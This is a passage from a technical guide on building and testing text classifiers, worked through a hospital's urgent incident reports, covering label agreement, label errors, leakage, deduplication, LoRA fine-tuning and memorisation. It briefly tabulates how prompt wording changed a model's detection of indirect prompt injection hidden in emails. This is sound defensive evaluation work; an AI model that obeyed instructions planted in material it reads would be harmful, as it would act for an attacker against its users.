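They agree on 960 reports, or 96%. But most reports are routine, so two experts who marked 5% of reports at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

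$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each expert uses each label. By chance, both would say "urgent" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of reports and "routine" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so $p_e$ is 90.5%. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no better than chance.

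In the table, at least one expert called 70 reports urgent, but both experts called only 30 of those urgent. If the hospital tested the first expert against the second expert's labels, the first expert's recall would be 60%. A similar score for a model against the same labels is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model. Kappa also depends on the base rate. If half the reports were urgent, 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. For both reasons, the whole table is worth publishing along with kappa.

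Next, the experts should go through the 40 disputed reports, and a third colleague should decide any they can't agree on. If 25 of the reports concern equipment that broke and was then repaired, the guide needs a rule for such cases. The experts should add it, relabel the reports it affects and try the new guide on a fresh sample. Other reports will stay disputed because they don't contain enough information. The hospital should keep both original labels and the final one for each of these, and give the model's results with and without these reports. Deleting them would make the test easier than the model's real work, as it probably did in the *SecureBreak* dataset described earlier.

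### What wrong labels do to a test

A few wrong labels can badly distort test results when one class is rare. Suppose a test set has 50 truly urgent and 1,000 truly routine reports, and the experts mislabel 1% of the routine ones as urgent. The test set now has 60 reports labelled urgent. A perfect classifier flags only the 50 that really are urgent, so its measured recall is 50/60, or 83%, and the team would look for a weakness the model doesn't have.

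Errors in the other direction affect the score less. If the experts mislabelled 5 of the 50 urgent reports as routine, the perfect classifier would still have a measured recall of 100%, and its precision would fall to 90%. To catch the errors that matter more, a second expert can reread every test report labelled urgent, which here means 60 readings instead of 1,050. This check won't find urgent reports mislabelled as routine, so the hospital also needs to reread a random sample of the reports labelled routine.

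Wrong labels can also inflate a model's score. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored image classifiers on a benchmark of pictures that earlier models had got wrong. When corrected answers were accepted alongside the original ones, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, and about half of its original errors were on images for which none of the originally accepted answers was correct. But this scoring still gave credit for matching a wrong original label. In a stricter comparison without that credit, the score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because 26% of the model's former errors were now counted as correct but 13% of its former successes were now counted as wrong.

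The net effect of such changes can differ between models. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between systems' rankings before and after correction, on a task that turns questions into database queries. Correcting the labels could likewise reverse the hospital's choice between a prompted and a fine-tuned model, especially when the two models' results differ by only two reports.

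Labels on hard cases need particular care. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high in benchmarks derived from ImageNet. A hospital that builds a test from reports its first model got wrong should expect to collect mislabelled reports along with the difficult ones.

A trained model can help find labeling errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) ranks training images by how likely their labels are to be wrong. The ranking's AUC was 0.90 to 0.97 on mistakes made by human annotators and above 0.99 on mistakes the researchers inserted at random. Human mistakes are harder to find, probably because people tend to confuse things that look alike.

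Having experts reread only the reports on which the model disagrees with the label works well for cleaning training data, but it can bias a test set. The experts will correct the label errors that count against the model and leave those that count in its favour. In a test set, they should also reread some reports on which the model and the label agree, without knowing which kind each report is.

Identical texts with different labels are another sign of trouble, and finding them takes no model at all. If five reports say "pump alarm, unit replaced" and three carry the label "urgent", a classifier that sees only the text can match at most three of the five. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, turns this into an upper limit on accuracy:

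$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \max_c n(t,c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of records and $n(t,c)$ is the number of times text $t$ carries label $c$. The ceiling was 79.4% for California's purchase records, which buyers had sorted into 13,399 categories, and 98.4% for Washington State's records of online marketplace purchases, which have much longer descriptions. Some of the conflicting labels in California's records arose because the publisher had kept only one code for orders that had several. The formula does not count errors in texts that occur only once, so the true ceiling may be lower.

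### Labels from a language model

A team short of expert time may ask a large language model to label the training reports, but the wording of the prompt can change the labels drastically. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four prompts for detecting indirect prompt injection (instructions to an AI system hidden in material such as an email).

| Prompt | Attacks found | Harmless texts flagged |
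|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names the type of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Adds three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

A classifier trained on labels from the first prompt would learn to label most attacks as harmless, and one trained on labels from the last prompt would learn to flag many ordinary emails as suspicious.

Random mistakes in training labels partly average out, but systematic ones don't. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that a "student" model trained to match a "teacher" model's outputs also takes on the teacher's systematic errors. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) similarly shows mathematically that, under its assumptions, a student trained on the teacher's single best label gets a class right under exactly the same condition as the teacher. Training on the teacher's two best labels relaxes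 the condition, but this doesn't help with a yes/no task, where the two best labels are always "yes" and "no".

*Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) has the clearest measurements. It trained small models, called students, to estimate where people in pictures are looking. Across ten sources of labels, those with more label error generally produced students with more error, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. When each model was scored on labels from its own source, two students had errors of 0.17, against 0.21 for a model trained on human annotation. Scored against the human annotation, the two students had errors of 0.30 and 0.33. Gaze estimation is very different from text classification, but a hospital that tested its model on machine-made labels would face the same problem, because copying the labeller's mistakes would raise the model's score. The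 probes for high-stakes conversations described earlier have this weakness, since GPT-4o both wrote their training examples and labelled their test texts.

Expert checking can make machine labels usable, at least for broad classes. *ATBench* (2026) is a safety test made of records of AI agents at work, with machine-made labels that five reviewers checked in full. The reviewers changed the safe/unsafe verdict on only 5 records, but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk, on 129 unsafe records. Because they started from the machine's labels, they may have accepted some doubtful verdicts.

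Having experts check a random sample of labels is safer than having them check only the low-confidence ones, because in the gaze study the labelling model's confidence did not identify its wrong labels. The hospital could have its experts label a few hundred reports, compare the output of several models and prompts with those labels, and use the best combination to label only the training data. The labelling model also must not have learned from the test reports, since its labels could then carry information about them into training, a risk noted in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*.

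### Removing duplicates

Staff may submit a form twice or paste in wording from an earlier report. The hospital should look for these duplicates before dividing the data, so that no test report has a copy in the training set.

Exact copies are easy to find once a program has removed differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. For near duplicates, a common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of five words and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of runs:

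$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) flagged pairs of texts with a similarity of at least 0.8. That threshold is strict for short reports. A 20-word report contains 16 five-word runs, and changing one word in the middle alters 5 of them. The two versions then share 11 of 21 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.52, so the method would miss the pair. A report needs about 49 words for the method to flag a copy with one such change.

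Boulila and colleagues show that text matching can miss many related posts. Their collection of 262,276 mental-health posts included 113,081 variants, which a program had made by swapping synonyms and deleting words. When they split the collection randomly, text matching flagged 29.1% of the test posts as near duplicates of training posts. They then matched each variant with its most likely original and found that 50.2% of the test posts were related to a post in the training set, including 30.0% of those that text matching had not flagged.

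The worst case was the schizophrenia class, with 500 original posts and 34,500 variants. For every test post in this class, the training set contained another version of the same post, and the class's F1 was close to 1. When the researchers split the original posts first and allowed variants only in the training set, F1 fell to between 0.62 and 0.77. They could not check for shared authors or dates because the merged file had not kept them. The hospital should keep such details with every report, even though they will not be given to the model.

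Training and test data can share text even when they share no identifiers. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests models that check translations of problems into formal language. No problem number appears in both its training and test data, yet 31.4% of the test rows repeat a training problem word for word. The repeats made little difference to the score, which was 0.961 on all rows and 0.955 on the unseen ones. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found that 19.4% of test articles in a fake-news collection were also in the training set, and that removing duplicates lowered F1 by only 0.7 points. The articles were so easy to classify from their style that memorising them added little.

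### Keeping related texts together

Two reports can be related without sharing a sentence, for example when a nurse and a doctor describe the same fall. The remedy is to give related texts a common group identifier and assign whole groups to training, validation or test. The group may be a patient, an author, a site or a source text. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of how to identify the authors of Romanian texts, states the condition for source texts as

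$$G_{\text{train}} \cap G_{\text{test}} = \emptyset$$

with the same condition for the validation set. If long texts need cutting into pieces, the cutting comes after the split, so that all pieces of a text stay on one side.

Ülgen and colleagues tested their classifier with both kinds of split. On a random split, a small Turkish BERT model reached an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.88 for urgent reports. When all reports on one patient stayed together, the figures were 0.90 and 0.80. Leakage would be expected to produce a difference in this direction, but each test set had only 40 reports, and the model got 37 right in one and 36 in the other, so the difference could have occurred without leakage.

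Larger datasets give clearer results, but the results differ. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) found that separating authors lowered F1 by about 0.7 points. Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, found a much larger effect when they reproduced a common method of preparing long posts. This method cuts the posts into pieces, copies pieces from the rarer classes until all classes are the same size, and only then divides the data.

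| Study and model | Texts kept together | F1, random split | F1, grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ülgen and colleagues, BERT | same patient | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* | same author | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Hammad and Rababah, logistic regression | pieces and copies of a post | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Hammad and Rababah, support vector machine | pieces and copies of a post | 0.83 | 0.63 |
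| Hammad and Rababah, XGBoost | pieces and copies of a post | 0.96 | 0.67 |

These are macro F1 scores, except in the anxiety study. The damage seems to depend on how similar the related texts are and how well the model can memorise. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, led logistic regression by 27 points on the leaky split and by 1 point on the clean one, so a team using the leaky split to choose a model would have picked the model that memorised best.

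Gupta found that leakage can also hide a model's real advantage. In a random split of the purchase records, about 61% of the test descriptions also appeared in training. On one of the two collections, a fine-tuned language model of the BERT family looked no better than a program that copied the label of the most similar training text. The fine-tuned model was 2.3 to 3.6 points ahead under all three alternative splits, which grouped identical texts, held out suppliers, or held out the latest period.

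Gupta also compared the estimates with real use. A simple word-based classifier scored 56.0% on Californian descriptions it had seen in training and 31.9% on new ones. In a commercial system, human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the suggestions made for comparable new text. This acceptance rate is much nearer to the classifier's score on new descriptions, though the close match is partly luck because the companies using the system had their own categories.

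Some repetition between the training and test sets is legitimate because it will continue after deployment. Organisations buy the same things again, and the same nurses will keep writing reports after the hospital installs its classifier. The split should therefore separate whatever will be new in use. For a single hospital, that means keeping all reports about the same incident or patient on one side of the split. Separating authors matters more if staff change often, and separating whole sites matters more if other hospitals will use the model (see the section on unseen sources). Grouping by everything at once may be impossible, because shared patients and authors can link most of the reports into one group.

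Grouping also leaves fewer independent cases. The suicide-risk dataset described above has 1,635 posts but only 153 authors. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) uses the same posts and keeps each author's posts in one of three parts. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* measured the resulting noise by comparing two configurations that differed only in their random seed. With 32 authors in a single test set, their scores could differ by 0.056. When five rotating test sets covered all 153 authors, the difference shrank to 0.014. A small team should rotate whole groups through the test set when it compares models, and keep a separate test set for the final evaluation.

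### Holding out the latest reports

A deployed classifier works on reports written after its training data. Wards change their forms and equipment over time, but a random split mixes old and new reports, so it doesn't test how the classifier handles later changes. The hospital could instead use the latest 800 reports as its test set and divide the earlier 3,200 by patient and incident into training and validation sets. If an incident has reports on both sides of the cut-off date, the hospital should remove the earlier ones from the training set. The share of urgent reports in the test set may then differ somewhat from 5%, which is useful to know.

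A time-based split reveals a model's reliance on a feature only if that feature changed during the period. In Verma's fake-news collection, average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, was 0.9995 on a random split, 0.9964 on later articles and 0.9475 on topics absent from training. The publishers' house styles stayed the same over time, so a model that relied on them still did well on later articles. A model that relied on the hospital's bed codes would also do well on later records if the intensive care unit kept the same form.

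Ülgen and colleagues also tested their model on 39 reports from 2022, the year before their training data began. It was 82% accurate and found four of the six urgent reports. But a different physician had labelled these reports, so the drop in accuracy may be due to differences in the physicians' judgement as much as to the change of year. If the hospital's experts change, the new ones should relabel some old reports to check whether they apply the labels differently before a drop in accuracy is attributed to the model.

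Once the test set is complete, someone outside the training team should store it and record each use. Experts can still correct its labels before the final test, as long as they haven't seen the model's answers.

### Adding rare cases to the training data

The hospital has only 120 urgent reports for training and may want more. Reading another 1,000 reports at random would yield about 50 urgent ones, so it makes sense to search for likely cases. Katz and colleagues searched for adverse drug events by looking for patients whose medicine had been replaced by another from the same class within 30 days. At first they also required a recent emergency visit. Of the 1,085 notes they labelled, 355 (33%) described an adverse drug event.

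They drew their test set from the same selected notes, which makes its precision a poor guide to ordinary ones. Consider a classifier with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 10%, like the hospital's:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 33% | 79% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 7% |

Recall may also change, because the search could find only events that led to a change of medicine, and a model may do worse on events that didn't.

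The hospital should therefore add the extra cases only to the training set and leave the test set as it came from the wards. The added cases must date from before the cut-off and have no related cases in the test set. Copies of rare cases should also go only in the training set. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers models for appendicitis in children, lists balancing the classes before splitting the data as a common source of inflated results.

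Searching for extra urgent reports can create an annotation artefact. If the hospital finds them by searching for "pump", it should also add the routine reports from that search, so that the word alone does not predict the label. Training on a higher share of urgent reports also tends to make the model's estimated probability of urgency too high for ordinary reports, so the team has to set the alarm threshold on validation data at the natural base rate. A test set at that rate will contain few urgent reports, and the section on rare and costly errors includes a calculation of how many it needs.

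## Training the model and stopping before it memorises

The hospital now has 2,400 labelled reports for training and 800 for validation. It has to choose a starting model, a loss to minimise and a stopping point. The stopping point needs the most care, because a model trained for long enough can memorise the labels of all 2,400 reports.

### The starting model

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, may work better with a classification layer than instruction-tuned models, which have also been trained to answer requests. Yousefiramandi and Cooney used 2,252 patent documents that experts had sorted into five classes. With a classification layer, a base Llama model of 1 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85, while its instruction-tuned version reached only 0.60. When the researchers trained the same two models to write the label instead, the base model scored 0.77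 and the instruction-tuned one 0.80. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 could easily be luck.

A team could also start from an existing guard model. This makes sense if the team's classes resemble those the guard model was trained on, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the team defines harm differently from the supplier, it may need much of its data to override the supplier's definition. A guard model has no obvious advantage for classifying incident reports.

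A BERT-style model is also worth training for comparison. On the patents, ModernBERT, with 149 million parameters, scored 0.852, and the best Llama model with a classification layer scored 0.860. ModernBERT processed about 90 documents a second, compared with about 2 for the Llama model. *VRLLM* (2026), which classifies table records written out as text, found BERT-style models much worse in a trial with a million examples, so the scores may not be this close on larger datasets.

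Training a model only to classify also damages its ability to write text, and *CLSGen* (2026) found that the damage starts as soon as training begins. The section on putting the classifier into use discusses such side effects further.

### The loss, and how to weight rare cases

The usual loss, described in the first section, is called cross-entropy. Averaged over $N$ training reports, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

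Here $x_i$ is a report and $y_i$ is its correct label. A model that ignored the text and gave every report a 5% chance of being urgent would have a loss of 0.20. If the validation loss never falls below 0.20, the model's probabilities are no better than the base rate.

If the model writes its label as text, the loss should cover only the label. A language model predicts every token it reads, so a 300-token report would otherwise contribute 300 predictions about the report's wording and one about its urgency. *VRLLM* computes the loss on the final label token alone. When the model is in use, the program takes the scores $z$ of the two label tokens and rescales them into a probability:

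$$p(\text{urgent}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{urgent}}}}{e^{z_{\text{urgent}}} + e^{z_{\text{routine}}}}$$

Only 120 of the 2,400 training reports are urgent, so routine reports dominate the average. Class weights can change this:

$$L_w = -\frac{\sum_i w_{y_i} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_i w_{y_i}}$$

Giving urgent reports a weight of 19 and routine ones a weight of 1 makes the two classes count equally in training. This has much the same effect as adding 18 copies of each urgent report, so those 120 reports become easier to memorise and the scores come out too high. The predicted odds of urgency rise about 19-fold, so a report with a true 5% chance of being urgent gets a score near 50%. The section on rare and costly errors covers how to correct this.

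Weighting can also make training erratic, because about two-thirds of batches of eight reports would contain no urgent report, and any urgent report that did appear would count 19 times. With batches of 32, only a fifth would contain none.

The hospital can lower its threshold with or without class weights, so the weights are useful only if they improve how the model ranks reports. It could train without class weights first, then try a weight of 4 or 5 and keep it if the model finds more of the urgent reports in the validation set at the same false-positive rate.

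Focal loss is a common alternative that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies correctly and confidently. Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, tested it on six language tasks with ten runs each. On three tasks, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ended up giving every text the same label in all ten runs, even though the researchers had searched for the best setting.

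One proposed method reduces the influence of correctly classified examples early in training and gradually restores it. It raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8% for RoBERTa-large and from 77.7% to 80.0% for the Llama model. The evidence so far comes from the method's inventors, so the hospital could reasonably try it only if ordinary training fails.

### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA leaves each chosen weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

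$$W' = W + BA$$

The program also multiplies $BA$ by a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 2,048 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 2,048 columns. Training therefore adjusts 2 × 16 × 2,048 = 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% of the number in $W$. $B$ normally starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour. After training, the program can permanently add the scaled $BA$ to $W$, and the classifier then runs as fast as the original model.

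The main advantage of adjusting fewer weights is that it saves memory, because the training program has to store extra figures for every weight it adjusts. Yousefiramandi and Cooney also compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits each, which let them train models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single graphics card.

Training few parameters with LoRA does not rule out memorisation. At the capacity Tan and colleagues measured, even the 65,536 parameters for a single matrix could store the hospital's training labels more than fifty times over, and LoRA usually adapts many matrices at once. In Yousefiramandi and Cooney's experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama at rank 16 had 11.3 million trained parameters.

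Lowering the rank is therefore a poor safeguard, though a very high rank can reduce accuracy. Arunan (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained DistilBERT and RoBERTa on 500 examples at eight ranks from 1 to 128, with seven runs at each. On sentiment classification, RoBERTa's validation loss rose from 0.271 at rank 32 to 0.642 at rank 128, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.8%.

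Arunan attributes this to overfitting from excess rank. But always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693 on a two-class task, so a loss of 0.642 more likely means that the model learned almost nothing in several runs. The learning rate was the same at every rank and may have been too high for the largest matrices.

In *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026), however, raising the rank from 4 to 16 lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's validation loss from 0.883 to 0.808. That task was answering questions, which involves learning more than a yes-or-no rule. Rank 8 or 16 is a reasonable choice for the hospital, which can compare the two on validation data.

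### Learning rate, batch size and number of passes

The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. With 2,400 reports and batches of eight, an epoch takes 300 steps.

Recent studies used fairly similar settings. The table includes *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* (2025), which adapted a Mistral model to speech transcripts.

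| Study | LoRA rank | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinzuti and colleagues, unsafe mental-health text | 16 | 0.00005 | 8 | 1 |
| *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* | 16 | 0.00005 | 8 | up to 6 |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney, classification layer | 8 or 16 | 0.0002 | 8 | up to 20 |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney, written label | 64 | 0.0002 | 8 | 5 |
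| Arunan, sentiment and paraphrases | 1 to 128 | 0.0005 | 16 | 3 |

Pinzuti and colleagues probably needed only one epoch because their dataset was much larger than the hospital's. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection* (2025) trained models for up to ten epochs, but the best ones reached their highest validation F1 after two or three.

A lower learning rate delays memorisation without preventing it. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. At a learning rate of 0.0002, its loss on test problems fell and then rose again within ten epochs. At 0.00002, the loss stayed fairly low for ten epochs, but after 20 it had reached a level similar to that at the higher rate. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA made the rise begin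 earlier, at around the third epoch.

The hospital could start with a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 16 and a limit of five epochs, then try half and twice that learning rate.

### How memorisation appears during training

The usual sign of memorisation is a training loss that keeps falling while the validation loss rises. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026) recorded an extreme case when they used LoRA to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a larger model's solutions to a few hundred competition problems. Their model had to write out whole solutions rather than classify inputs, but the curves show the pattern clearly.

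| Training step | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 |
| 600 | 0.014 | 0.616 |
| 800 | 0.013 | 0.787 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 |

A training loss of 0.004 means the model gave the correct next token in the training solutions a geometric mean probability of about 99.6%. For validation solutions, this mean fell from 69% at step 200 to 44% at step 1,000. The trained matrices had only 0.15% as many parameters as the full model.

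Baral and colleagues then trained five models for 200 steps each. These solved 69.4% of the competition problems on average, compared with 67.6% for the model trained for 1,000 steps and 64.7% for the original model. Some of the competition problems were also in the training set, so these scores don't measure how well the models handle new problems. A separate test of 500 problems gives better evidence of learning. The 200-step models solved 73.1% of them, and the original model solved 70.1%.

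*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes a task closer to the hospital's. Part of the task was judging whether customer conversations at a financial firm complied with its rules. The researchers trained on 188 transcripts. Training loss fell from 0.322 to 0.017, while validation loss reached its lowest point, 0.131, at step 60 and then rose. By step 100, validation loss was about nine times the training loss. They had only 21 validation transcripts, so the best stopping point could easily have been somewhat earlier or later.

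Not every run reaches the point where the model starts to memorise. In the control-systems study, validation loss fell with each epoch in all six experiments and never clearly rebounded. A fixed rule such as "three epochs" would have stopped some of these models too early or too late, so the hospital has to track validation loss in its own runs.

### Why loss can rise while accuracy holds

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher probability, whereas the loss depends on the probability itself. Suppose a model gets the same 90 of 100 validation reports right at two points in its training:

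| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class, 90 reports it gets right | 90% | 99% |
| Probability of the correct class, 10 reports it gets wrong | 30% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average loss | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The loss more than doubles because the model now assigns probabilities close to 100% to its ten wrong answers. If a nurse checked every report with an urgency score between 20% and 80%, she would see all ten mistakes from the earlier version and none from the later one. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would think the two versions were equally good.

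In Arunan's experiments with DistilBERT on sentiment, raising the rank from 8 to 64 increased validation loss from 0.385 to 0.403, even though accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.0%. Arunan attributes this to the higher-rank models still choosing the right class but giving less reliable probabilities. That is plausible, but the change in loss is smaller than the usual variation between runs at either rank, so the result illustrates how loss and accuracy can rise together but is not strong evidence of it.

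Ruan and colleagues found a much larger divergence when they compared the same model after three and ten epochs. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 75.6% to 76.4%, but perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, was about 4.5 times as high. The ten-epoch version also averaged 58.1% accuracy on six other sets of problems, down from 60.2%, and lost more accuracy when the researchers added a harmless opening sentence to the prompt.

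Part of the rise in perplexity may not matter for mathematics, because a problem can have several valid solutions and the model may give more probability to the wording it memorised. This explanation does not apply to classification, where each report has one correct label and a higher loss means that the model gave those labels less probability.

LoRA doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence either. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared it with training all the weights of RoBERTa-large. On one task, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 3.6 percentage points with LoRA and 7.2 with full training, but on another it was 4.6 with LoRA and 3.5 with full training. Under both methods, most predicted probabilities were close to 0% or 100%.

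### Random seeds and failed runs

Changing the random seed can change the result of training a great deal. The seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, including the starting values of a new classification layer and the order of the reports.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the random seeds. One task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had about 2,500 training examples, close to the number the hospital has. Accuracy on this task had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points over 625 runs, and some runs did little better than always choosing the more common answer. The best run reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% reported for the same model in earlier papers. Some of that gain was luck, because the researchers picked the best of 625 runs using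 only 277 validation examples.

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) concluded that the failures many researchers had blamed on small datasets were an optimisation problem, because the model had too few training steps to recover from a bad start. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and found that many runs failed after the usual three epochs. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full datasets would have taken, only one run failed.

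*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) found that training also failed because the usual program for updating BERT's weights left out a correction that keeps the first steps small. Restoring the correction, raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate all made failures less common. Current software normally includes the correction.

Bui and Wang later followed the recommendations of both papers, but RoBERTa-large still had an average standard deviation of 11 points across six tasks. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model was steadier, at 2.4 points. In a further test on one task, LoRA made RoBERTa-large's results vary less, but in some runs the model still ended up giving every text the same label. At the hospital, accuracy would not reveal such a run, so the team should look at recall or AUC for every run.

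Across both patent datasets, four of Yousefiramandi and Cooney's eight runs of the 3-billion-parameter model mentioned in the first section failed to converge. They left these runs out of their averages, and advise others to train at least six times and report only the runs that converge. Discarding a failed model before deployment is fine, since the failure shows up on validation data, but leaving it out of the reported results is misleading because a hospital that retrains the model needs to know that half of its attempts may fail.

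Even runs with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five random seeds on BoolQ, the yes/no question task described earlier. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. At the hospital, the random seed could partly determine which urgent reports the model misses.

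Combining several models reduces this dependence. When Bui and Wang had nine RoBERTa models vote, average accuracy was 85.3% and the standard deviation 0.6 points, compared with 78.7% and 11.1 points for single models. Three models were not enough to remove the failures. The gain was much smaller for Llama, whose average accuracy rose from 77.7% to 79.0% with five models. Every extra model has to be run on each report, though that may be practical at a hospital that receives a few dozen a day.

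### A procedure for the hospital

The hospital first has to choose the validation measure that determines when to stop training. Recall is closest to what it cares about, but is coarse with only 40 urgent validation reports. Loss is a better default, particularly if staff will see the scores, because it uses the predicted probability for every report and is sensitive to overconfidence. AUC is a reasonable alternative if the hospital needs only a ranking. The team should calculate the loss without class weights so that it can compare runs with each other and with the base-rate loss of 0.20.

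1. Write down the measure, the settings to compare and the stopping rule before training.
2. Train with one group of settings, and record the training and validation results at least once per epoch.
3. Stop when the chosen measure has not improved for two epochs, and keep the weights from its best point.
4. Repeat with at least five seeds, and report the mean, the spread and every failed run.
5. Run the same program on shuffled labels.
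6. Choose the final model or group of models, then use the test set once.

An invented run might look like this:

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Urgent reports found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.23 | 29 |

The last column uses a threshold that flags 10% of routine reports. Training would stop after epoch 4, and the hospital would keep the version from epoch 2. That version finds one fewer urgent report than the versions from epochs 3 and 4, but this difference is too small to outweigh its better probabilities. By epoch 5, the model still finds 29 urgent reports, but its loss is worse than if it had given every report a 5% chance of being urgent.

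Waiting two epochs prevents a single bad measurement from ending the run. In the Alzheimer's study, the program measured validation loss after every step and stopped after three measurements without improvement, so a few unlucky batches could have ended training. Measuring often helps find better versions of the model, but it also makes a high score by luck more likely. Dodge and colleagues found that checking ten times per epoch raised the best validation score they could expect, probably for both reasons.

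For the shuffled run, the team randomly reassigns the 2,400 training labels and leaves the validation labels unchanged. The text now contains no information about the training labels, so the model can only push training loss well below 0.20 by memorising. If that happens within two epochs, the real run has had time to memorise too. If the loss stays near 0.20 over those two epochs, most of what the real model learned in that time was probably a pattern shared between reports.

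The validation AUC of the shuffled run should be near 0.5. With 40 urgent and 760 routine reports, chance will often produce anything from 0.41 to 0.59, so the team should shuffle several times before suspecting an error in its program. If the team also picks the best epoch of each shuffled run, the average of those best scores shows how much picking the best epoch inflates the result. This check can't detect shortcuts, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between bed codes and urgency.

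Picking the best of five seeds would inflate the validation score, just as picking the best settings does. The hospital could instead deploy the run with the median score, or average the probabilities from all five runs, and then test whichever version it will deploy.

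## Finding accidental clues to the label in the data

Before training a language model, a team can use simple classifiers that run in seconds to search its labelled texts for annotation artefacts. The main check dates from 2018, when two groups of researchers hid half of the text from a classifier and found that it could often still predict the label.

### Labelling a sentence pair from one sentence

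The task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The best-known dataset, SNLI, has about 550,000 pairs. Paid online workers read a photo caption, which became the first sentence, and wrote a second sentence for each label. A sentence such as "The dogs are asleep" could have any of the three labels when read alone. A classifier that sees only the second sentence should therefore do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time.

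Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained FastText on the second sentences alone, and it was right 67.0% of the time. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a neural network. They tested ten datasets in all, and on six of them they did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. The table shows some of their results.

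| Dataset | Where the second sentence came from | Commonest label | Second sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote it to fit a label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | people wrote it to fit a label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | a program filled in a template | 65.4% | 86.6% |
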